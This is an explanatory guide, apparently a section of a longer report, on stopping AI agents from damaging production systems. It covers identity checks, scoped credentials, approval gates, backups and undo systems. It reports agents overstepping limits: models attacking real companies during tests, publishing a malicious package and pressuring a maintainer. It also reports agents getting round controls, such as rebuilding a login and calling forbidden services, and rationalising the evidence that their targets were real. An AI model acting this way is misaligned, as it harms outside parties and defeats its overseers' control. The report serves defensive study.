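| The program lost its working memory | A saved record of the call | 100 more recoveries | 100 to 100 |

The perfect recovery scores are less informative than the other results, because each comparison removed the feature the agent needed to recover. Wang repeated the two safety tests on an on-disk SQLite database and counted nine duplicate effects and three unsafe changes with the weaker interfaces, and neither with the stronger ones.

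The benefit of showing an agent more information depended on the model. Giving agents a way to check the actual result reduced wrong claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already avoided these errors by reporting its results cautiously. Protection against duplicates also helped GPT-5.6 Sol less than the other two.

None of Wang's tasks asked an agent to tell staging from production, so the results are only indirect evidence for environment labels. Wang also caused every fault on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often such faults occur in ordinary use. The closest test is probably the one in which data or permissions changed before the action, because there too the agent acted on a false belief about the system. In that test, the better interface informed the agent and could also block a change whose conditions no longer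 held. A tool that returns the environment's name with every result is easy to build and probably helps, but Wang's results give more support to a tool that tests a condition itself before it acts.

### Prisma 8 and the version marker

Prisma 8, the toolkit's redesigned version, builds such a condition into every migration. The developer keeps a contract, a file that lists the tables, fields and indexes the application needs. Each database has a marker that records which version of the contract it satisfies, and each migration specifies the version it starts from and the version it produces. If a migration goes from version 12 to version 13 and the database's marker is at 11, Prisma stops before changing anything.

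The new version also plans migrations differently, by comparing two versions of the contract without connecting to any database. It therefore needs no shadow database and has no field for the address of one. This prevents the July mistake more reliably than any label could, at least for developers who have moved to Prisma 8. Others may delay moving because it still lacks some features of the previous version.

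Prisma had already tried warnings. Madden argues that agents often get past them, partly because the error message may include the option that overrides the warning. Since version 6.15, Prisma has refused to run its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person explicitly consents. Prisma 8 has no command for resetting a database. A separate command for updating development databases stops if a change would destroy data and lists the operations that would destroy it. An agent can still accept these operations with an option, but the option covers only those on the list.

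Each operation in a migration comes with its own tests. For example, an operation that adds a phone number column first checks that the column doesn't exist, and afterwards checks that it does. Prisma also assigns each operation a class, such as "destructive", so a reviewer or an automatic rule can find the dangerous steps without reading every command.

This is the vendor's account of its own product, and Madden cites no outside test of it. Madden also overstates one claim, that a migration sent to the wrong database by a wrong connection string will be refused. That is true only if the two databases are at different versions. Staging and production are often at the same version between releases, and an exact copy of production must be. Prisma keeps the record of applied migrations in the database itself, so a full copy would include it.

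Suppose the shop's staging and live databases are both at version 12. The agent writes a migration to version 13 that removes a column it believes nobody uses, and intends to try it in staging. If the settings file contains the live address, the version marker still matches and the migration runs on live orders. The migration's own tests also pass, because the column exists in both databases. The agent needs to know which database it is connected to, and the version marker can't show that when both are at the same version.

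Madden also concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from opening its own connection and running any command. Prisma can report afterwards that someone has changed the database's structure outside the toolkit. It presumably wouldn't detect that someone had deleted every order, since the empty table would still have the right structure.

### The identity check, step by step

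The identity check has six steps.

1. **Declare the target.** Before the task begins, a person records each system the agent may change, with its environment and a unique identifier, in a place the agent can't edit. The word "staging" alone isn't enough, because a company may have a dozen staging databases.
2. **Find every address in the call.** A command may involve more than one system, and the July deletion happened through an address in a secondary field. The tool replaces variables such as `DATABASE_URL` with their actual values first.
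3. **Ask the target for its identity.** The tool uses the same connection and credential that the action will use. A question sent by another route might reach a different system.
4. **Compare the answer with the declaration.** The two must match exactly.
5. **Stop on a mismatch or on silence.** A timeout, an error, a missing record or two conflicting answers all count as a mismatch.
6. **Act at once, on the same connection.** If the tool reconnects or waits, the address may by then lead somewhere else.

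The question in the third step depends on the type of system. The shop's team might use these questions once it has replaced the live mail key on its staging server.

| Target | Question | Answer required |
|---|---|---|
| Container | What does the file that its template creates contain? | The number of the current task |
| Staging database | What is in its identity table, and what identifier has the host given it? | "Staging" and the declared identifier |
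| Payment account | How does the key begin? | `rk_test_` |
| Customer email | Which account at the mail provider does the key belong to? | The account that delivers to the test inbox |
| Live order database | None | No declaration exists, so every call stops |

The identity table, which the team adds to each database, has one row containing the name of the database's environment. Like Prisma's marker, it is copied with the rest of the database. If the team refreshes staging from production, the copy's row will contain "production", and the check will stop the agent until someone corrects the row. If the team turns a staging database into the live one, the row will still contain "staging". The check therefore also needs an identifier from outside the database that a copy doesn't inherit, such as the one its host assigned. The team should update the declaration whenever a system's role changes.

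The tool should check the environment label itself, and the agent should not be able to override the result, because agents sometimes explain away evidence that a system is live. This check covers only calls that go through the tool, so the team also needs to restrict what the agent's credentials can do.

Tools designed to erase data need a stricter form of the check. Before wiping a shadow database, for example, a tool could require a mark that exists only in databases set aside for wiping. A production database would lack the mark, so the tool would stop even if the agent had entered the production address. Developers would have to run one command to add the mark to each scratch database they supply. This check would have saved the 22 tables.

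### A worked example with 400 resources

Suppose the shop has grown to 400 cloud resources. Of these, 300 are labelled staging, 95 are labelled production and five have no label. All five unlabelled resources belong to production, and so do two of those labelled staging. The labels look excellent by ordinary standards, since 395 of the 400 resources have one and 393 of those labels are correct.

The agent may change anything that counts as staging. If unlabelled resources count as staging, it can change seven production resources. If unlabelled resources count as production, five of those seven are protected, but the agent can still change the other two, which are wrongly labelled as staging.

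To see how much this matters, suppose the agent changes 20 different resources a month, chosen at random from those open to it. With two production resources among 300, the chance that it changes at least one of them is

1 − (280 × 279) / (300 × 299) ≈ 0.13.

| Unlabelled resources count as | Open to the agent | Production resources among them | Chance of changing at least one in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
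| Staging | 305 | 7 | 38% |
| Production | 300 | 2 | 13% |

The rule cuts the risk by about two thirds and has little downside. If one of the five had been a forgotten test server, the agent would have had to wait until somebody labelled it. Google Cloud similarly recommends attaching a safe default value for tags that control access to the whole organisation, so that every resource inherits it unless someone overrides it. Here the safe default would be `environment: production`.

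But a monthly chance of 13% comes to about 81% over a year if the agent chooses independently each month. The default can't help with the two mislabelled databases, because they have labels. An identity check won't help either if the team drew up its list of permitted targets from the labels, because both databases will be on the list and their identifiers will match.

Spot checks are also unlikely to find the two mislabelled databases. Someone who inspects 50 of the 300 resources at random has only a 31% chance of finding at least one. It is better to have a script compare all 300 labels with evidence that doesn't come from the labels, such as whether a resource receives requests from customers, holds a live payment key or sits in the production account. The team can leave the 95 production labels until later, since a test system with a production label merely inconveniences the agent. If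 the two databases are in the production account and the agent's credentials work only in the staging account, the agent can't change them, however they are labelled.

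## Enforcing the limits outside the agent

An identity check covers only calls that go through the tool that runs the check. To keep an agent out of production by every route, a team needs controls that the agent can't edit, switch off or bypass. These range from giving the agent no route to production to letting it act there once a person consents. Allowing action with consent makes the agent more useful but leaves more room for mistakes.

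### Why an instruction is not a boundary

An instruction to stay out of production makes a forbidden call less likely, but if the model produces the call anyway, the instruction doesn't stop the surrounding software from carrying it out. The model also reads the instruction along with log entries, error messages and web pages, so anyone who can write to a log or a support ticket can insert text that contradicts it.

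Microsoft describes several such failures in Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in live cloud systems. Its instructions required five safety checks before it shut down a virtual machine. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it matched the situation to a past case in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down. The agent had valid access and was not under attack.

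Software that enforces a rule is also unreliable if it runs where the agent can change it. In an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of its own control program, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk. Microsoft now runs the agent's commands in a separate virtual machine that has no access to the control program's files.

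Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that makes fewer forbidden calls wastes less time having them refused. But a team shouldn't count on instructions when it works out what the agent could damage.

### Withholding access to production

The strongest control is to give the agent no credential for a system and no network path to it. This stops every direct call, including kinds that nobody thought to forbid. Withholding the credential alone isn't enough, because some services don't require one. When Microsoft's agent was asked to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, it sent the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The network allowed this even though the prompt prohibited it. Microsoft now blocks outgoing connections by default, at a boundary that the agent's machine can't modify.

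The drawback is that the agent can't see production either. If a fault appears in only one live order, a person has to find that order and copy the relevant details into staging. The block can also fail through a system the agent is allowed to use. For example, an agent that needs GitHub to fetch code could also send data out through GitHub, so a list of approved sites is only a partial defence.

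If staging and production are in separate accounts, an agent can have full control of staging and no access to production, even if it confuses the two. The team then has to maintain two sets of users, settings and permissions. The separation fails if someone connects the accounts for convenience, typically by giving one deployment system access to both, because an agent that can change what that system deploys can then change production.

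When a task requires access to production, the team can issue a credential that permits one kind of operation on one system for a few minutes. The narrow scope usually protects more than the short lifetime does. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a token that expired after 15 minutes would have lasted long enough. The team can limit a token's scope only if the issuer offers that option, and it also has to know what each token permits. Crane said he would never have stored his token if he had known it could delete production volumes, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*.

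Microsoft keeps its own credentials out of the agent's machine. When a program such as Git asks to log in, it receives a placeholder that is useless anywhere else. A proxy outside the machine relays the program's requests, checking each one and replacing the placeholder with a real credential. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, such as pushing one branch to one repository. The agent never receives the real credential, so it can't save or leak it. But the team has to build the proxy and specify the permitted operations, and the proxy will still let through a mistaken operation if it is permitted.

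An agent's access should also depend on who is using it. Otherwise, a junior member of a team that shares one agent could use it to make changes they don't have permission to make themselves. Microsoft therefore sets the agent's tools, credentials and visible memory according to the user's role, and never gives the agent more authority than the user has.

### Limiting what the agent can destroy

A read-only role lets the agent examine a live system but not change it. This suits diagnosis, which is mostly reading, though someone else then has to make the repair. The team should withhold write permission, not just open the connection in read-only mode, because a user of the PostgreSQL database can switch a read-only session back to writing.

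A read-only role does not prevent writes if the agent can read a credential that permits them. In one investigation, Microsoft's agent found a customer's credential in a code repository. The agent repeated the credential in its report and stored it in memory, with a reminder that the credential was off limits. Microsoft is now testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it.

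Deletion protection makes a cloud provider refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the protection off. Amazon offers it for managed databases, and its only drawback is an extra step when a team wants to remove one. It stops a command that deletes the whole database, but not one that empties every table, because emptying the tables doesn't delete the database. It also fails if the agent's credential can turn it off, because the agent can then disable the protection with one call and delete the database with another. Only an administrator should have permission to change the setting.

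Delayed deletion keeps a deleted resource recoverable for a set period. Amazon, for instance, waits between 7 and 30 days before destroying an encryption key, because nobody can read the data once its key is gone. The delay protects the data but doesn't prevent an outage, since the resource usually stops working immediately. The team also keeps paying for storage, and personal data that a customer asked it to erase is kept longer.

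A delay before deletion helps only if someone notices the scheduled deletion in time. With a 48-hour window like Railway's, if a rarely used archive is deleted at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the team has until 6 p.m. on Sunday to recover it. Every scheduled deletion should therefore alert a person, and the agent should not have permission to shorten the delay.

### Approval gates

An approval gate is the weakest of these controls, because the action remains possible and preventing harm depends on one person's attention. But unlike a permission setting, a reviewer can tell a deletion the team wants from an identical one it doesn't. Microsoft notes that the same operation can be routine or catastrophic, depending on the target and the evidence for acting. In production, Microsoft's agent can read freely, but it needs approval to make changes and cannot delete anything.

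A gate fails if the agent can get the same result another way. Microsoft's approval policy did not cover the route its agent used to shut down the virtual machine. The company also recently found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still available through another channel. Putting the gate where the real credential is kept is safer, since any route to the target has to use that credential.

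A gate can also fail because the person doesn't understand the request. The researcher who completed the GitHub login gave the agent credentials that the control program should have managed, presumably without realising it. A wiki on agentic AI recommends that each request list the exact actions, their risk, expected outcome and scope, and how to reverse them, and that the agent ask again if the plan changes materially. The request should also show the target's environment and identifier, taken from the identity check because the agent's own description may be wrong.

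### Autonomy by environment

Applying the same controls everywhere would either slow the agent down in a sandbox, where mistakes do little harm, or give it too much freedom in production. According to the wiki's summary, a playbook that Anthropic published on 21 August 2026 varies the agent's freedom by environment. In development, the agent deploys its own changes. In production, it prepares a release and a named manager authorises it. A hook, a script that runs automatically at a fixed point, enforces this rule. Staging falls between the two. When the agent works within the automated release process, it runs in a sandbox with short-lived tokens and no standing production credentials.

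Under this division, the agent does most of the work. It can find the fault, write the repair, test it in staging and draft the steps for reversing it, so the manager only has to read the result and decide. According to the wiki, OpenAI staff have described a similar arrangement to the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, in which an agent follows a change through its rollout only after a person has approved it for production.

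The hook has to run on a system that the agent can't change. Microsoft warns that an agent sharing a machine with a hook can read, modify, stop or bypass it. The team also needs to make sure the release that goes live is the one the manager approved. The deployment system can record a digital fingerprint of the tested files and refuse anything that doesn't match.

### Do people read what they approve?

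The main objection to approval gates is that frequent requests slow the work and lead people to approve them without reading. Microsoft argues that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". Approving only the overall plan doesn't solve this, because the agent can depart from it between any two steps.

There is fairly good evidence that people find approval requests a nuisance. Salomon and colleagues describe developers who turned off approvals because the prompts interrupted their work. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval about twice as often as new users. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, asking for approval of every write would have interrupted an ordinary run about one and a half times on average.

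There is less evidence that people approve requests without reading them. The wiki reports that reviewers became a bottleneck when every doubtful result went to them, but it gives no figures. A high approval rate wouldn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. A team could test for carelessness by occasionally inserting a harmless request that a careful reader would refuse, such as one that names the wrong database, and counting how often people approve it.

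The best way to keep approvals from taking too much of a reviewer's time is to require them only for the few actions that need them. Suppose a shop's agent makes 2,000 calls a month, and 500 of them change something. Approving all 500 at a minute each would take more than eight hours, and a minute may not be enough to spot a mistake. If the agent's permission table requires approval for only 30 of them, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each and finish in two and a half hours.

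Microsoft wants to reduce the requests further with a guard outside the agent that scores each action by its operation, its target and the evidence behind it. Low-risk actions would proceed without human approval. The company calls this the least settled part of its design and gives no error rates. When such a guard underestimates a risk, the action goes ahead unreviewed, so it seems best to use the guard for changes the team can undo and keep fixed rules for the rest.

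### Backups and the lost television season

Any of these controls can fail, so a team also needs backups that the agent can't delete, overwrite or cause to expire early. Teams usually store them in a separate account, where the live system can add backups but not remove them. A storage lock gives stronger protection. Under the strictest mode of Amazon's Object Lock, nobody, including the account owner, can delete a stored file before its retention period ends. The team can't shorten that period, even if it locked the wrong files or a customer asks it to erase their data.

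The loss of a Swedish television season in October 2026 shows the damage a failed backup can do, although AI's role in the loss is unconfirmed. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarises the first report, published in the newspaper Aftonbladet on 14 October. Unnamed sources said that the producers of *The Challenge*, a reality show, had given an AI agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. The agent had then supposedly deleted the whole project, destroying many hundreds of days' work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI involvement. According to Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, the show was due to start on 22 November and there was no backup to restore.

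*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that the deletion was a human error and involved no AI. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027. TV4 is an interested party, but its investigation is better evidence than an unnamed source. Unless new evidence appears, this case does not belong in a count of accidents caused by AI agents.

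A working backup would have limited the loss no matter who deleted the files. Keeping the raw footage was only a partial substitute, because the editing had taken so long. Rebuilding the shop's orders from payment records would be similarly slow.

Neither Priestley nor Prada explains why the backup failed. A team can find many such failures in advance by practising the restore, which is better evidence than a message that the backup job finished. Once a month, the shop could restore its newest backup into an empty database, time the restore, compare the number of orders with the live total and open a few orders in its own software. Anthropic's playbook, as the wiki summarises it, also advises teams to make each release reversible with a single command and to rehearse the reversal regularly in staging.

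### Undoing only what the agent did

Restoring a backup can erase other people's recent work along with the agent's mistake. Two research systems instead try to reverse only the agent's own steps.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt the saga, a database technique from 1987. The system pairs each step T with a compensating step C. If step j fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

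T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, (Tⱼ fails), Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

Their example is a trip with a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel booking fails, undoing all the earlier steps would mean cancelling the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. Cancellations may carry fees, so the traveller can end up with no bookings and less money.

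Chang and Geng tested four language models on planning problems. In one, an accident at 1 p.m. delayed traffic around the airport before a wedding. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although the original schedule had put that driver there at 12:40. Their system, SagaLLM, guards against such errors by keeping a log of completed actions outside the model. Chang and Geng report that it handled the accident correctly, but they give no success rates, and the tests involved plans, not real bookings. Kang and colleagues tried a simplified adaptation of the technique on τ²-bench and found that it raised the average reward in only seven of 18 combinations of model and setting. This is weak evidence about SagaLLM itself, because they did not reproduce the full system.

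Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, report more informative results. STRATUS repairs faults in cloud systems using separate agents for detection, diagnosis, repair and undoing. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read. The system measures the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L,

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, L the number of unhealthy machines, and each w is a weight. Before a repair, the repair agent records the current state, s₀. It then runs up to 20 commands, which produce a new state, s₁. STRATUS keeps the result if the system hasn't crashed and

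μ(s₁) ≤ μ(s₀).

In STRATUS, if a repair plan fails, the undo agent reverses its commands, starting with the latest, and the repair agent tries another plan. STRATUS also rejects commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Each attempt therefore either leaves the severity no higher than before or is undone, so repeated attempts never leave it above its starting value. This guarantee depends on a perfect undo, which Chen and colleagues admit is hard to achieve when a change affects an application's own data or an outside system. It also doesn't limit the severity during an attempt. In one of their examples, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15, and customers would presumably suffer in the meantime. The severity score would also miss a wrong price that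 triggers no alert.

They tested three versions of STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retry without undoing | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Undo, then retry | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying solved seven extra problems when STRATUS first undid the failed attempt, but only one when it started from whatever that attempt had left behind. The best competing system solved six of the 13 problems. The sample is small, and the model was GPT-4o, from 2024. A newer model might succeed more often at the first attempt and gain less from undoing. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems. In eight ITBench problems, it relied on restarting a component to remove the simulated fault, which may not remove a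 real one.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a research review, finds that evidence for practices such as rolling back an agent's actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with less from live use. *UndoBench* (2026) should make comparisons easier by testing recovery separately from ordinary skill. It uses 36 workflows and 36 faults, such as a lost reply to a payment that went through.

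### The shop agent's settings

Suppose the shop now wants its agent to help with live orders as well as code. The team could use these settings.

| Target | Access | What the agent does alone | What a person does | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Full control, with connections to approved sites only | Edits, runs and deletes anything | Nothing | Start a new container from the code repository |
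| Staging database | A password that works only in the staging account | Reads, changes and deletes data | Reads the log | Reload last night's copy |
| Live order database | A read-only role on a replica | Reads orders and writes proposed changes as scripts | Runs or rejects each script | Restore from hourly backups in a separate, locked account |
| Payment account | Requests to a refund service that holds the key | Refunds up to $200 a day in total | Reviews refunds each evening and issues any above the cap | Ask the customer to return a mistaken refund |
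| Customer email | Requests to a mail service that holds the key | Writes drafts | Approves each message | Cancel within a 15-minute hold |

The live database has deletion protection, which only an administrator can turn off. The mail service accepts one recipient per message and 20 messages an hour, so nobody can email every customer by approving a single request. The agent can push code only to its own branches, because anything on the main branch goes live.

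Suppose a discount code fails and a customer pays $12 too much. The agent finds the order in the replica, reproduces the fault in its container and tests a repair in staging. It refunds the $12 without asking, then prepares the repair for release, drafts an apology email and asks the shop's manager to approve each. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the shop loses $12, but if the manager approves a faulty repair, the team has to reverse the release and may need the backups.

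Before relying on these settings, the team tests them from the agent's process by trying to write to the replica, refund $201 to a card the team owns, email two of the team's addresses at once, push a harmless change to the main branch and delete a dummy file from the backup account. All five attempts should fail.

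## Why agents take live systems for simulations

Agents do not reliably recognise live systems and leave them alone, which makes controls outside the agent more important. In 2026, Anthropic found four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. It had told the models, incorrectly, that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Most of the models saw signs that the systems were real but continued, usually after explaining the signs away.

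### The four incidents

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. They measure how well a model can attack computer systems, so Anthropic runs them without the safeguards that normally block such attacks. Anthropic's prompts did not limit where the models could look for the flag, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the exercises connected to the live internet.

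Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. In a longer assessment in September, it added a fourth incident, from January, and reported that a search of about 481 million records had found no others as severe.

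| Model | What it took the live systems for | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Other competitors' targets, inside a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into one outside system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
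| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded users' data and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took control of one outside system and read a person's details | It used up its budget |

Anthropic was most worried by Mythos 5, which reasoned early in the run that publishing the package would be wrong if the public registry were real. It then concluded that the registry was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities for its connections and partly because the systems' clocks read 2026. The authorities were real, and it was 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the simulation.

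Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in four separate runs. It identified the company as real, but treated two facts as permission: the company had almost the same name as the fictional target, and it could be reached from the exercise network.

In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems only after it had lost its target or failed to solve the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise running.

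### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its written reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in the other 27%.

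The two figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question that the original model had to raise for itself. But excluding the cases where the model took no position only raises the 1% to about 1.5%. A more serious problem is that the copies had not read the false briefing, which gave the original model reason to read the same evidence differently. The comparison shows that context changed how the model read the evidence, but not how much of the change came from the briefing and how much from a bias toward finishing the task.

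The briefing stayed the same throughout, so changes during the run are harder to attribute to it. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though it had seen more of the real internet by then.

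Its answers also depended on who seemed likely to read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 2% or less when asked why it was going ahead, although it had received no new evidence.

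Anthropic also used experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the translation contained some sign that the environment was real. The translations can contain fabrications, and Anthropic regards the results as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

### Changing the evidence

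Asking a model what it believes does not show whether the belief affects its actions, so Anthropic edited the record of the run, restarted Mythos 5 from the edited point and observed what it did next. At the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, the results were roughly as follows.

| What Anthropic added | Model said the target might be real | Model acted outside the exercise |
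|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% | 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | 45% |

The added signs, such as genuine or fake certificate details, changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. In one continuation, it wrote that the registry looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". Restarting from a point before the model had considered anything harmful gave a similar result, and it acted outside the exercise in 74–89% of continuations, whatever evidence it saw.

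If the model had acted because it believed the system was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it act less often. The result suggests that the stated belief was more an excuse than a reason. It could also mean that the model would stop only when it was nearly certain the system was real.

When Anthropic added an unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued its original attack. In 22% of continuations, it still tried to complete the task by looking for a simulated way to publish the package.

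Anthropic then tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It inserted the reminder shortly before a harmful action and varied the number of turns (steps by the model) between the two.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, in a run that lasted 1,881 actions. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity can outweigh an instruction, and it saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. It didn't report results beyond three turns, so it's unclear whether the figure levels off at 40%. The test may also exaggerate the effect, because each continuation began with the model's earlier harmful actions already on record.

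### The other two models

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, examined the question more carefully. After its target machine shut down automatically, it spent about 50,000 tokens, or word fragments, assessing whether the internet it had found was real. Some of the evidence was mixed, such as a missing well-known public file store and some implausibly fast replies, but the model leaned towards a simulation. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence real, while the original had judged only 31% real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

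Unlike Mythos 5, the model acknowledged at least some bias every time Anthropic asked, and it eventually stopped. Anthropic had presented this in July as an encouraging sign. In replays from the same point, however, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it backed off every time.

Anthropic also replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that allowed it to end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. When the replays started at the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it ended the task within four turns every time. When they started later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns 40% of the time. Agents may therefore be more likely to talk themselves into unacceptable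 actions when they have no acceptable way to give up.

For Opus 4.7, evidence that the company was real made little difference, since it already believed that. Evidence about permission made a large one.

| What Anthropic added | Continuations that touched the company's site | Continuations that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
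| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorized to access the site, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorized it, and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no permission. It could have worked this out during the run, but its reasoning questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. So labelling a system "real" may not protect it unless the agent also knows that it has no permission to access the system.

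### Faulty set-up or biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure occurs when a model does not act as its developers intend. On this view, the models followed their instructions under a false belief that Anthropic had given them. Such exercises normally include realistic detail, so a convincing target is not proof that something is wrong. Anthropic thought that a prompt clearly stating what was in and out of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

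Some of the later experiments support this explanation. Telling Mythos 5 plainly that the host was live stopped its original plan, and a plain prohibition stopped Opus 4.7. The harm also depended on outside network access, since no model could have reached another company from a sealed network. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, written after the September assessment, still treats the incidents mainly as a problem with how tests are supplied, because all four happened in exercises from one vendor.

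By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault for biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and recklessness, which meant continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts of their beliefs. The best support for the new view is that Mythos 5 kept acting after admitting that its target might be real, and that both Mythos 5 and the research model interpreted the same evidence differently outside an unfinished task than during one.

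The September methods also have weaknesses. A model doesn't write down everything that affects its choices, and its answers vary with the wording of a question. In the longer replays, another model invented the tool outputs, which may have differed from those of a real system. AI models graded most of the results, and Anthropic couldn't check every grade by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as the reminder test, than in any single percentage.

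In a separate incident, Mythos 5 decided that the maintainer of a real software project was simulated, even though it had not been told that it was offline. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran capture-the-flag exercises with internet access deliberately switched on and a prompt that described a competition. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, it submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The attempt failed.

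Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this incident for AISI with simulated tools. They applied up to 16 edits to the software-generated summary of the model's earlier work, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person or had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25.

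Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models used to argue that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. Every bad argument favoured a simulation, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so the researchers suspect motivated reasoning rather than a lack of ability. Because the maintainer was real, bad arguments would tend to favour a simulation anyway, which makes their one-sidedness weaker evidence than it seems. The 25 attacks are more persuasive, because the model carried them out in circumstances where it could give the right answer when asked directly.

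The AISI incident suggests that the false briefing was not the main reason for Mythos 5's behaviour. The faulty connection explains how the models in Anthropic's tests reached real companies, and the briefing probably made it easier for them to mistake live systems for simulations. But Mythos 5 made the same mistake without the briefing and persisted in it despite better evidence. The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 better, since that model responded to clear limits once it had them.

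Training may explain some of the bias. Much of training takes place in simulated environments, where a model that guesses it is in a simulation is right. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. Anthropic had also left out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now thinks this was a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released model averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8. Anthropic found no single root cause.

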